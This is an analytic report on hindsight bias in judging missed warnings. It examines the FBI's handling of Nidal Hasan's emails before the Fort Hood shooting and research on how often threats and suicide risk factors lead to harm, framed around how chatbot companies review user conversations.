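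Roese and Vohs say that a known outcome can properly guide the next decision, but is not a fair measure of a past decision by someone who couldn't have known it. People find it hard to keep these two uses separate. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports a 2023 finding by Groß, Kreis and colleagues that people who learned facts about a subject gave better estimates for new items, but also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. Reviewers who study a past attack may therefore get better at spotting the next one while getting worse at judging what their colleagues could have noticed.

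### Judging a flood precaution and an anaesthetist's care

Courts have to judge a risk after the outcome is known whenever somebody sues over an accident. In negligence cases, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, and a defendant who skipped a precaution that cost less than that may be liable. The court must use the probability as it appeared before the accident.

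Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can judge a decision using only what was known when it was made. They played a 30-minute recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. In one version, a city was deciding whether to employ a drawbridge operator during the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. In another version, the city had decided against an operator, a flood had followed, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. The same witnesses gave nearly the same evidence, and the judge told the students to use only what the city had known at the time.

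Of the students who were not told of a flood, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. Of those told that a flood had occurred, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable for not hiring one. One witness had testified that the river reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and never rose as high as the new bridge. A flood also required something to go wrong at the bridge, so the majority who decided against the operator had reasonable grounds.

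This experiment has some limits. It compared a planning meeting with a trial, where people may be readier to look for someone to blame. The participants were students judging individually, whereas a jury deliberates. With about 25 people in each condition, the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger than 34 points. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility of a *foresight bias*, in which people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, so the gap alone doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

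Knowing the outcome can also affect professionals' judgments. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

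The anaesthetists did not estimate probabilities, so the study can't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias. They may have thought a permanent injury had been more foreseeable, or they may have judged the same care more harshly because the injury was permanent. Either way, a company that asks experts to review a decision after a death should expect harsher verdicts than if the victim had recovered.

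### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate. They calculated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people and, in some circumstances, of nobody. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. If estimates follow a bell curve, 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't.

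Both reviews found larger effects with almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than with other material. The average of 0.39 may therefore be too high for case histories, which are more like a file of chat messages.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a list of replications kept by the open-science group FORRT, records a success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, has a similar title and an almost identically worded result, so the two may rest on the same sample. The bias appears in too many other studies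 for these failures to refute it, but its size clearly varies, and it may not explain every harsh verdict.

The evidence closest to chat monitoring comes from *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), in which people rated an offender's risk of reoffending from a written case. The study found hindsight bias among the 52 novices but not among the 49 forensic professionals. This is encouraging for companies that use trained reviewers, although 49 people divided among three conditions are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

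Roese and Vohs think that experience helps mainly where people get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do and clinical psychologists do not. A chat reviewer's work is more like the psychologist's, because a reviewer who dismisses a case may never find out whether the user harmed anyone.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people about the bias is the simplest remedy, and it usually fails. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which urging people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers didn't help. Weber and colleagues did find that raising awareness worked for their novices, so warnings may be of some use in risk assessment, but one small exploratory study is weak evidence.

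Asking people why another outcome could have occurred has worked better. In a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Some had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Roese and Vohs advise asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because a person who struggles to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

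To reduce the bias, people apparently have to produce the reasons themselves. In a third version of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. 56.0% held the city liable, practically the same as the 57.7% without the instruction. The judge only asked the students to think, whereas the physicians had to state reasons. This may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in subject and participants. When Guilbault and colleagues pooled the studies that had tried to reduce the bias, they found that it was no smaller than in other studies, so a remedy that sounds sensible may still have little effect.

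Hiding the outcome from the people who judge a decision prevents hindsight bias. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp proposed in 1989 that a jury should decide on negligence before it learns what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete cure, but a hard one to apply, because jurors can guess from the trial itself that there was an accident. A company could hide the outcome more easily by mixing an attacker's conversations with those of harmless users before asking reviewers to judge them. It would have to include the attacker's dull messages too, because a file containing only the alarming ones would reveal the outcome.

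The way investigators present a case can also affect hindsight bias. Roese and colleagues found in 2006 that a computer animation of a traffic accident more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram. A neat timeline of an attacker's worst messages might have a similar effect, although the experiment didn't test chats.

A written record is the best protection against memory distortion. If reviewers write down how high they think the risk is and why when they close a case, nobody has to reconstruct this after an attack. People may still think the attack was inevitable, but they can check what the reviewer believed beforehand.

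### When hindsight becomes an excuse for negligence

The experiments show that knowing the outcome shifts judgements on average, but a decision that looks bad in hindsight may also have been bad at the time. They therefore don't support hindsight bias as a general defence for missing a threat. If it were always a good defence, no one could ever be responsible for a missed threat, including a company that ignored a plain warning.

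A bad outcome is some evidence of negligence, because careless people have more accidents. Suppose that one reviewer in ten is careless, and that careless reviewers miss 40% of dangerous users while careful ones miss 20%. After one miss, the probability that the reviewer was careless rises from 10% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.18), or about 18%. The miss is relevant, but the reviewer is still more than four times as likely to have been careful as careless. Litigants use outcomes in this way. *Hindsight Evidence*, in the Columbia Law Review, describes disputes over whether a school's plan for a child was reasonable when the school made it. Families in these disputes bring later test results to show that the child did not progress.

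Evidence from before the outcome is stronger. If a colleague urged the company to call the police and a manager overruled them, or if the company's own rules required a referral that nobody made, the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. It also matters how often users who showed the same cues went on to commit violence, and how burdensome the skipped step would have been.

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can provide a further test of whether the criticism comes from hindsight. If eight in ten experienced reviewers who read the complete file without knowing about the attack would have escalated it, the company can't blame hindsight for the criticism. If only two in ten would have, the critics have a weaker case, but they could still be right, because a whole profession can underestimate a danger it has never seen. This is the foresight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski had in mind. Outcome-blind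 reviewers would then repeat the original mistake, and only figures on how often similar cases ended in harm could expose it.

The organisation may be at fault even when the individual reviewer did nothing wrong. Fischhoff called it "unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for errors made in a fallible system while doing nothing to improve that system. If a reviewer saw only one of a user's thirty conversations, it is reasonable to ask what it would have taken for the company to show the rest, and whether anyone had pointed out the problem before.

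## Fort Hood: the e-mails the FBI read before the attack

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. A court martial sentenced him to death in 2013, and the Army executed him on 5 December 2026, according to its *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026). Between December 2008 and June 2009 Hasan had sent 16 messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher in Yemen whom the FBI was investigating, and Awlaki had answered twice. The FBI intercepted all 18 messages, and its reviewers read every one before the attack.

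Unlike the Navy's most useful intercepts in 1941, which were left untranslated, Hasan's messages to Awlaki were in English. He wrote under his own name and included his telephone number, so the reviewers' difficulty was in interpreting the messages. The main account is the Webster Commission's final report (2012). William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, led the commission at the FBI's request. His team could question the staff involved and search the FBI's databases, but the published version has classified details blacked out, including some numbers that matter here.

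### Two reviewers and a preacher's inbox

Awlaki was born in New Mexico and had preached in San Diego and Virginia before he moved abroad. In some lectures he urged violence against the United States, but he also answered everyday questions about divorce or fasting, and anyone could write to him through a form on his website. An agent and an analyst in the FBI's San Diego office read what the investigation collected. They mainly wanted to learn what Awlaki was planning. The agent called finding dangerous people among his correspondents a "fringe benefit".

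The agent spent about three hours a day on this reading and the analyst about 40% of his time. Between Hasan's first message and his last, they reviewed 7,143 documents, usually 65 to 70 per working day and sometimes as many as 132. About one in 400 was part of Hasan's correspondence. They had to label each document as they read it, marking, among other things, whether it was "of interest" and whether it was "pertinent" under the FBI's rules. The Webster Commission cites research in which trained reviewers doing similar work found only about 75% of the relevant documents.

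### The first message and the lead to Washington

On 17 December 2008 Hasan asked Awlaki about Muslims in the American armed forces. He mentioned soldiers who had killed or tried to kill fellow soldiers in the name of Islam, and asked whether Awlaki would consider such men martyrs if they died. The analyst showed the message to the agent, who marked it as of interest and asked military colleagues whether the sender was a soldier, but their first search found nobody.

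Hasan's second message, on 1 January, praised Iran's government for speaking openly and asked about unity among Muslims. The agent marked it as not of interest. Six days later a colleague found an army officer named Nidal Malik Hasan at Walter Reed, a military hospital in Washington. The agent then searched for a reply from Awlaki and came across the second message again. He now had the first message beside it and knew that the writer was probably an officer, and this time he thought it worth passing on.

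The agent sent both messages to the FBI's Washington office as a *lead*, a request for another office to investigate. He classed it as routine and left Washington to decide what, if anything, to do. He wrote that the messages were not "overtly nefarious" but that the contact would be of concern if the writer really was the officer. He expected Washington at least to interview Hasan, but he did not plan to follow the case himself.

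He also considered a wider intelligence report, which could have alerted senior defence officials, but decided against it because a colleague misread Hasan's entry in the personnel database. The database listed him as a "Comm Officer", meaning commissioned officer, and the colleague took this to mean communications officer. The agent feared that a communications officer might see the report and learn of the investigation.

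### Sixteen more messages, read one at a time

Over the next five months the same two reviewers read the rest of the correspondence without connecting it to the lead.

| Date in 2009 | Message | Reviewers' label |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Hasan argues that firing rockets into Israel may be permissible | Not of interest |
| 18 January | Hasan defends Hamas at greater length | Not of interest |
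| 16 February (two messages) | Hasan asks for other ways to donate to Awlaki's website | Not of interest |
| 16 February | Hasan invites Awlaki to award a $5,000 prize for an essay praising Awlaki | Not of interest, changed the next day to of interest |
| 19 February (two messages) | Awlaki declines; Hasan offers financial help within the law and asks him to recommend a wife | Not of interest |
| 22 February (two messages) | Awlaki asks Hasan about himself; Hasan describes his life and career | Not of interest |
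| 28 February | Hasan sends a survey of Muslim opinion on American policy | Not of interest |
| 28 February | Hasan sends an article about an imam who serves the US military | Of interest |
| 3 March | Hasan offers to pay the website's domain fee | Of interest, but not pertinent |
| 7 March | Hasan asks Awlaki to keep his details and telephone him | Possible foreign intelligence |
| 25 May | Hasan praises Awlaki as a man who does not fear blame | Not of interest |
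| 31 May | Hasan discusses whether suicide bombing is permissible | Analyst: needs review. Agent: not of interest |
| 16 June | Hasan asks about a lecture against taking Jews and Christians as protectors | Not of interest |

In his reply of 22 February, Hasan wrote that he had joined the US military at 17 and was finishing his training as a psychiatrist. San Diego had not been certain when it sent its lead that the writer was the officer at Walter Reed. For anyone who remembered the lead, this message would have largely confirmed that he was.

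The message of 31 May is the most worrying. Hasan described a speaker who compared a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades with a suicide bomber who kills enemy soldiers to prevent an attack. Hasan wrote that this logic "seems to make sense to me", and he assumed that such a bombing was acceptable even if it also killed innocent people. The agent dismissed the message because Hasan seemed to be reporting somebody else's opinion. It would have looked worse next to the December question about soldiers who kill soldiers. Even so, "enemy soldiers" did not necessarily mean Americans, and no message in the series mentioned a plan, a target or a date.

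### Four hours in Washington

The Washington supervisor did not read the lead until 25 February, nearly 50 days after San Diego sent it. He gave it to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department. FBI staff customarily had 90 days to finish routine leads, and the investigator opened this one on the 90th day, 27 May. He and the supervisor closed it within four hours.

The investigator confirmed Hasan's rank and security clearance and found no link between Hasan's telephone number and any FBI target. He searched one FBI case system for Hasan's e-mail address and found only San Diego's lead. The intercepted messages were in another database, which he later said he had not known existed. By that day it held 12 further messages from Hasan and both of Awlaki's replies.

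He also read about 65 pages of Hasan's electronic personnel file, in which Hasan's superiors praised his research on Islam and military service. The Army had promoted Hasan to major ten days earlier. The investigator concluded that Hasan had written to Awlaki for his research. He and the supervisor decided not to interview Hasan, partly because this might reveal that the FBI was reading Awlaki's mail. They also thought that an interview would harm Hasan's career, and FBI rules called for the least intrusive method that would work. They told San Diego that Hasan was not "involved in terrorist activities" and that Awlaki had not answered his messages, although Awlaki had first replied in February.

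The San Diego agent found this inquiry "slim". On 12 June one of his colleagues e-mailed Washington to ask why nobody had interviewed Hasan or contacted his commanders, and whether Hasan was Washington's informant. The Washington investigator offered to look again if San Diego had more information. San Diego did not realise that it did, although its reviewers had by then read 15 more messages in the correspondence. The colleague remembered the investigator saying in a later call that Washington did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites, but the investigator did not remember the call. Neither office took the disagreement to FBI headquarters.

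### Why nobody linked the messages

When San Diego sent the lead, the database did not automatically link a new message to earlier ones from the same sender. Reviewers had to remember the name, keep their own notes or run a search. The agent relied on memory and notes, and the analyst kept a spreadsheet. Neither wrote down Hasan's name or address, because they considered him Washington's responsibility and of little use to the Awlaki investigation.

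Searches could also miss messages. The Webster Commission searched the full text of the database for Hasan's e-mail address and found only nine of the 18 messages, although all 18 contained the address. In messages sent through Awlaki's website, other characters stood directly beside the address, so the software did not recognise it. A search by participant found all 18. An investigator who chose the wrong kind of search could therefore have found half the messages and believed he had them all.

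After the attack, the FBI changed the database to link related e-mails automatically. The Commission concluded that this would still have missed Hasan's first seven messages, because he sent them through the website form and the site's own account forwarded them. It recommended software that groups documents by meaning, which might connect messages that one person sends from several accounts.

It is harder to say what reading the full sequence would have changed. The Washington supervisor said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the additional messages, but he said this after the shooting, and Hasan did not write about suicide bombing until four days after Washington closed the inquiry. A good search on 27 May would have found Hasan's defence of Hamas, his offers of money and his request for a wife. These messages did not fit the research explanation well and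 gave good grounds for an interview, but they contained no threat.

Reading Hasan's private e-mail in the autumn would not have revealed the attack either. He bought a pistol on 31 July, and the Army told him in October that he would go to Afghanistan. The Commission read the 184 surviving e-mails that he sent or received in the two weeks before the shooting and found no evidence of imminent violence. On 30 October he wrote to his brother about repaying a debt, a power of attorney and what to do with his property if he died. The Commission judged that a soldier was likely to write such a message before going to a war zone, although it now reads like a farewell.

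Linking a person's messages is easier for a chatbot company, because every message in an account carries the same identifier. The company could still repeat the FBI's mistake if a reviewer judges a case once and never sees what the user writes next. San Diego had already raised an alert about Hasan, so forwarding his later messages to whoever was handling it would not have required anyone to pick him out from Awlaki's other correspondents again.

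### What the Army knew about Hasan

The FBI never saw much of the evidence about Hasan because the Army held it. *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011) describes this evidence in a report to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee by its two senior members. In August 2007 an instructor stopped a class presentation by Hasan after about two minutes, when other officers objected to his argument that the war on terror was a war on Islam. According to classmates, he defended suicide bombing in class at least twice. In three written pieces he said that Muslim American soldiers might kill their comrades. A supervisor tried twice to persuade him to leave the Army, and the heads of both his training programmes ranked him in the bottom quarter.

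Hardly any of this reached his official evaluations. One said that his work had "extraordinary potential to inform national policy and military strategy". The Washington investigator could see the evaluations but not the files that Hasan's local superiors kept. The file he read therefore omitted nearly all the warning signs and gave him a harmless explanation for the messages.

Hasan's papers and slides are stronger than the rest of the Army evidence because they date from before the attack, so hindsight cannot have altered them. The accounts of the two officers who called him a "ticking time bomb" come from interviews that a Defense Department review held after the attack, when the officers may have remembered their earlier worries as firmer than they were. His superiors also disagreed about him. One considered him devout but not extremist, and another thought his proposed survey of Muslim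 soldiers was a legitimate project.

An investigator who telephoned Walter Reed could have learned that Hasan's classmates had complained about him, and those complaints would have been a much better reason to interview him than the first two messages alone. Combining the two sets of records would still have left some doubt, because an officer who had proposed a study of Muslim soldiers' religious conflicts might well ask a preacher about soldiers who had killed comrades.

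### The Commission's precautions and findings

The Webster Commission judged each action by what the FBI knew or could have found at the time, and declined to guess whether other choices would have prevented the attack. It searched the FBI's main databases to see what they would have shown on four dates, from the day of Hasan's first message to the day before the shooting. Apart from the correspondence itself, it found nothing that would have helped. It also compared Washington's inquiry with a checklist that FBI headquarters sent to its offices in September 2009, after the inquiry but before the attack, so the shooting had not influenced the standard. The checklist would have required Washington to search the database it missed.

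The Commission disagreed with some of the labels in the table above, including the one on the suicide-bombing message, but acknowledged that it was using hindsight. It would not call those labels unreasonable without seeing them alongside the nearly 20,000 other documents that the two men had reviewed since March 2008. It did not ask reviewers who knew nothing of the attack to judge the messages.

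The review still found plain errors. It called the 90-day wait to open the lead unreasonable and the inquiry "belated, incomplete, and rushed". It rejected the reasons for not interviewing Hasan, because agents often use a pretext for interviews and could have asked him about his research, for instance. It also criticised both offices for leaving a dispute about an army officer to Defense Department investigators. These criticisms don't depend on hindsight alone, since the San Diego office had complained about the lack of an interview in June, almost five months before the attack.

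The Commission did not recommend disciplining anyone, because nobody had broken a written rule and often there was no rule to break. It concluded that the conditions in which the San Diego reviewers worked were unreasonable, rather than their actions. Its 18 recommendations included:

- a written rule on which office is responsible for a lead, and a way to take disputes to more senior staff
- a limit of two weeks to assign a routine lead and normally 90 days to complete it
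- a ban on putting investigators in charge of inquiries into employees of their own department
- database training for investigators before they join a task force
- a second team to look for patterns across a large collection, and checks on samples of the reviewers' decisions.

The Commission also asked whether changes the FBI had already made would have helped in this case. For example, the FBI had abolished leads that the receiving office could ignore, but the Commission thought Washington would still have done the same four hours of work.

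### The Senate's harsher verdict

Lieberman and Collins also tried to guard against hindsight bias. They considered what officials had looked at and what else had competed for their attention, and focused on faults in the system. They still concluded that the FBI and the Defense Department together had enough information to detect Hasan's "radicalization to violent Islamist extremism", though they accepted that neither had known the time, place or nature of the attack.

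Much of the disagreement comes from what information each inquiry counted as available. The Commission examined the FBI, whose databases contained no sign of a coming attack. The senators also counted what Hasan's classmates and superiors knew, although no single official had all of it. They thought the FBI's Washington office, which checked whether Hasan was involved in terrorism, should have asked the broader question of whether he was becoming an extremist who might turn dangerous. The Commission was more cautious about that broader question, because extreme opinions are legal and many people who hold them never become violent.

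The senators' case is strongest against the Army, which could act without predicting a shooting. In their view, it could have disciplined or discharged Hasan for his conduct as an officer. Doing so required only something like strategic warning, while arresting him for planning an attack would have required evidence that nobody had.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release, *“Ticking Time Bomb” Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*, goes further than this evidence allows. A discharge or an interview might have stopped Hasan, but nobody can know whether it would have. A panel led by John McLaughlin, a former acting head of the CIA, was more cautious in 2010. It found missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds" of detecting him, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

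Neither the senators nor the Commission published a comparison group. Lieberman and Collins list other Americans who admired Awlaki and later faced terrorism charges. One of them, Zachary Chesser, wrote to him in 2009 and, like Hasan, received two replies. But the list includes only people whom prosecutors had charged, so it can't be used to work out how many correspondents never hurt anyone. The San Diego office had sent other offices leads on some of Awlaki's other correspondents. The number of leads is blacked out in the Commission's report, which also doesn't give the number of those people who turned out to be dangerous.

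## How often threats and warning signs are followed by violence or suicide

To judge how alarming Hasan's messages were, an investigator would need to know how many of the other people who wrote to Awlaki in similar terms became violent. Nobody has published that count, but researchers have done similar counts for students who threatened classmates and for patients at risk of suicide. Warning signs look much less alarming in this research than in studies that start with attackers and search their pasts.

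### Looking back from attacks

The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examined 41 planned attacks that current or recent students carried out at American schools between 2008 and 2017. The Secret Service knew enough about 35 of the attackers to look for earlier warning signs, and all 35 had shown some. Twenty-nine (83%) had threatened someone or revealed that they meant to attack. The average attacker had shown five of ten kinds of worrying behaviour, such as growing anger or an unusual interest in weapons, and 14 had shown such behaviour for more than a year. The Secret Service concluded that many of the attacks could have been prevented.

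*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files on 63 people, most of them adults, who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. On average, others had noticed between four and five kinds of worrying behaviour in each of them. Thirty-five (56%) had told a third party that they intended to hurt someone, which researchers call *leakage*. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) looked at 170 people who took part in public shootings between 1966 and 2019 that each killed at least four people. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had leaked their intent, but only 35, about a fifth of the 170, had mentioned a shooting. Twelve of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools had leaked their intent.

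Some of this leakage came too late to help. More than a third of the school attackers made a threat or stated their intent within an hour of the attack, although some of them had also done so earlier. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 study of the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, records leakage as present because he posted a message online about one minute before he started. Percentages of attackers who showed leakage count a message like this the same as one posted a month before an attack.

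A chatbot company might also never see the leakage. Two-thirds of the leakers in Peterson and colleagues' sample had told somebody in person, and only ten had leaked online. The sample goes back to 1966, so the online share is probably higher now, but someone who tells a colleague about a planned attack might not tell a chatbot.

People who did hear a threat often had reasons to ignore it. According to the U.S. Secret Service, some classmates thought the attacker was joking, or had heard him make earlier threats that he didn't carry out. They were wrong in these cases, but a study that includes only attackers can't show how often people who ignore threats for these reasons are right.

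### Why a comparison group matters

These studies estimate what share of attackers had given a warning sign, but someone monitoring conversations needs to know what share of the people who give the sign will attack. In an invented example, 10 of a state's million students will attack someone at school this year, and 8 of those 10 have made a threat. If 50,000 students who won't attack have also made threats, about one in 6,000 of the students who made threats will attack. If only 32 have, one in five will. In both cases, a study of the attackers would find that 80% had made threats.

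Silver and colleagues call their study purely descriptive and warn readers not to treat the behaviours as predictors, because they made few comparisons between the shooters and other people. They did make one for suicidal behaviour. A third of the shooters had thought about or attempted suicide in the year before the attack, whereas a national survey found that 4% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. The definitions differ somewhat, but suicidal signs seem to have been about eight times as common among the shooters. Even so, knowing only that someone has considered suicide gives practically no reason to expect a shooting, because 4% of American adults is roughly ten million people, and the FBI counted 30 active shootings in 2017, the most it had recorded in a year.

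Comparing attackers with one another doesn't show how often threats are followed by violence. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had once received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking their intent, and they interpret this leaking as a cry for help. This may explain which attackers talk beforehand, but it doesn't show that people in counselling who talk about violence are likely to attack. Winch, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings*, compared shootings that took place with ones that were prevented. That comes closer to answering the question, but everyone in both groups was involved in a plot, so the study can't distinguish a student with a plan from one who makes a bad joke.

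Professionals' risk judgements can look worse than they are when only the patients who died are counted. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. How informative those judgements were depends on how many of all their patients staff rated that way. If it was 95%, the other 5% would account for 12% of the deaths, and their risk of suicide would be about two and a half times that of the patients rated low. The judgements would then contain some information, although most deaths would still occur in the low-risk group because it is so large.

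### Following students who made threats

A 2013 law requires every public school in Virginia to have a threat assessment team, which judges whether a threat is serious and tries to resolve the conflict behind it. For *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, Cornell and Maeng (2020) collected 1,865 cases from the 2014–15 school year in which a student had threatened somebody else. Of these, 23% were threats to kill, and another 14% involved using a weapon.

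In about 97% of cases, nobody knew of any attempt to carry out the threat. Schools reported averting 49 attempts, all batteries or stabbings, and reported that students had carried out 13 threats. Most of the 13 were assaults or fights. One student stabbed another with a pen, but no school reported a serious injury.

Newer studies have found more violence. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) followed 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools, and 1,533 of them (10.9%) resulted in an attack. Only 38 cases, or about one in 370, involved a serious injury. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review for the research organisation CNA, describes a study of 166 schools in five states that found 234 attempted attacks, in about 10% of cases. Schools averted 57 of the attempts, and 7 caused serious injury. Two smaller studies found attempts in 2.5% and 17%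 of cases.

The gap between Virginia's 3% and Florida's 11% probably has more than one cause. Schools may differ in which threats they refer to a team and in whether they record a shove in the corridor as an attack. Serious injury is easier to define, and it was very rare in all three of the larger studies.

The teams' judgements did help to separate the dangerous cases. The guidelines that many schools use call a threat *transient* if it is not serious, for instance an angry remark that the student takes back, and *substantive* if it calls for protective action. Daviess gives the share of each class that led to an attempted attack:

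| Team's classification | Five-state study | Florida study |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious substantive threat | 29.2% | 30.2% |
| Serious substantive threat | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Transient threat | 8.0% | 7.0% |

A substantive threat was roughly three to five times as likely to lead to an attack as a transient one. Even so, most students who made the gravest threats did not attack anyone. The teams also had much more information than a message provides, because they could interview the student, the parents and the intended victim.

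Transient threats still matter because there are so many of them. In Virginia, teams judged about two-thirds of threats not to be serious. If 7% of 600 transient threats and 30% of 300 other threats led to an attack, there would be 42 attacks from the first group and 90 from the second. Nearly a third of the attacks would then come from students whose threats the team had judged not to be serious. Daviess describes a Denver student who killed another student and himself in 2013 after a team had assessed him as a low-level risk.

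These figures have limitations. Schools reported the outcomes of their own cases, so the figures leave out any attack that a school never learned of. Dewey Cornell, who worked on both the Virginia and the Florida research, is also the main developer of a widely used set of threat assessment guidelines, as the Virginia report discloses. For 2016 to 2018, Virginia collected details only of attempts to carry out threats that teams had placed in the highest class. It found 18 such attempts among 8,683 threats to others, with no injuries, but this method leaves out any attack by a student whom the team had underestimated.

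Preparation may be a stronger warning sign than the threat itself. All 77 adolescents in *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* had threatened a school massacre, but 46 had made no preparations, only 20 had definitely made some, and only 14 clearly intended to carry out the threat. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a monitor should give more weight to a user who asks how to get into a building than to one who says he would like to burn it down, though even a user who makes preparations may not attack.

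All of these studies cover only threats that someone found worrying enough to report. Cornell and Maeng note that nobody knows how many threats students make in total. Software that scans every message also picks up jokes, song lyrics and angry outbursts that no classmate would report, so the share of threatening messages that lead to violence is probably well below the school figures.

### Whether intervention explains the low rates

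Few students may have carried out their threats because the schools stepped in. Virginia's schools told the parents in 82% of cases, increased their monitoring of the student in 55%, and suspended the student in 43%. Cornell and Maeng do not claim the low number of attacks as a success. They write that many of the threats were not serious and might have come to nothing without any assessment.

According to Daviess, the great majority of assessed students never receive a management plan, because the team decides that there is no threat or only a transient one. More than nine in ten students whose threats were judged transient did not attack anyone, although their schools had done comparatively little to stop them. The schools may still have warned them or phoned their parents, so this figure doesn't show what happens when nobody responds.

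The objection is stronger for serious threats. About 30% of these led to an attempted attack even though the schools responded, and without a response the figure might have been 40% or 80%. A trial could measure that figure only if schools left some serious threats alone, which no school could defend. Daviess reports comparisons with other schools, but these cover counselling, suspensions and bullying, so they can't show how many attacks the teams prevented.

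Intervention may also provoke violence. Seventeen of the 41 attacks that the U.S. Secret Service studied took place within a week of a break in the attacker's attendance, such as a suspension, an illness or a school holiday. Nobody can tell whether suspensions raised the risk without knowing how often students return from such breaks and attack no one.

If Virginia's schools had stopped nine attacks for every attempt they recorded, which is a very generous assumption, about two-thirds of the students still would not have attempted an attack even if no one had intervened.

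### Predicting suicide

Researchers have tried to predict suicide for much longer than school attacks, and with far more data. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from a 50-year period, all of which followed people over time. The studies gave 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Any one factor, such as a diagnosis or an earlier attempt, predicted suicides and attempts only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

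*Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, points out that no therapist would judge a patient by one or two factors. Statistical models can weigh many at once. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 of these models and concluded that they classified people accurately overall, but that "their accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero", as quoted in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*. In most of the models, at most 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so, according to *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*.

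Both halves of that conclusion can be true because suicide is rare. A model that classified every patient as safe would nearly always be right, but it would miss every patient who went on to die by suicide. According to the 2026 review, prediction is still too weak to support useful clinical judgements about individuals.

Suicidal thoughts are a weaker sign of suicide than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* summarises studies of psychiatric inpatients and recently discharged patients, in which having such thoughts less than tripled the odds of suicide. Among patients with mood disorders, the odds were about 1.5 times as high, and this difference could be due to chance. Suicidal thoughts may be a stronger sign among chatbot users, because these studies compared psychiatric patients with one another, and even the patients without suicidal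 thoughts were probably at more risk than the general public.

Prediction looks much better where the harm is common. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, researchers ranked emergency department patients by risk, using the patients' own answers along with other data. Among the quarter of patients whom the best one-month model ranked highest, 30.7% attempted suicide within a month, and they accounted for 64.8% of all the attempts. These figures imply that about 12% of all the patients made an attempt, and that the model placed about 20% of those who did not in the top quarter.

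If the same model worked equally well on a population in which one person in 10,000 will attempt suicide within the month, it would still identify 65% of those people and flag 20% of everyone else. But its precision would fall from 30.7% to about 0.03%, or one correct alert in about 3,000, because a much larger share of the population would not attempt suicide.

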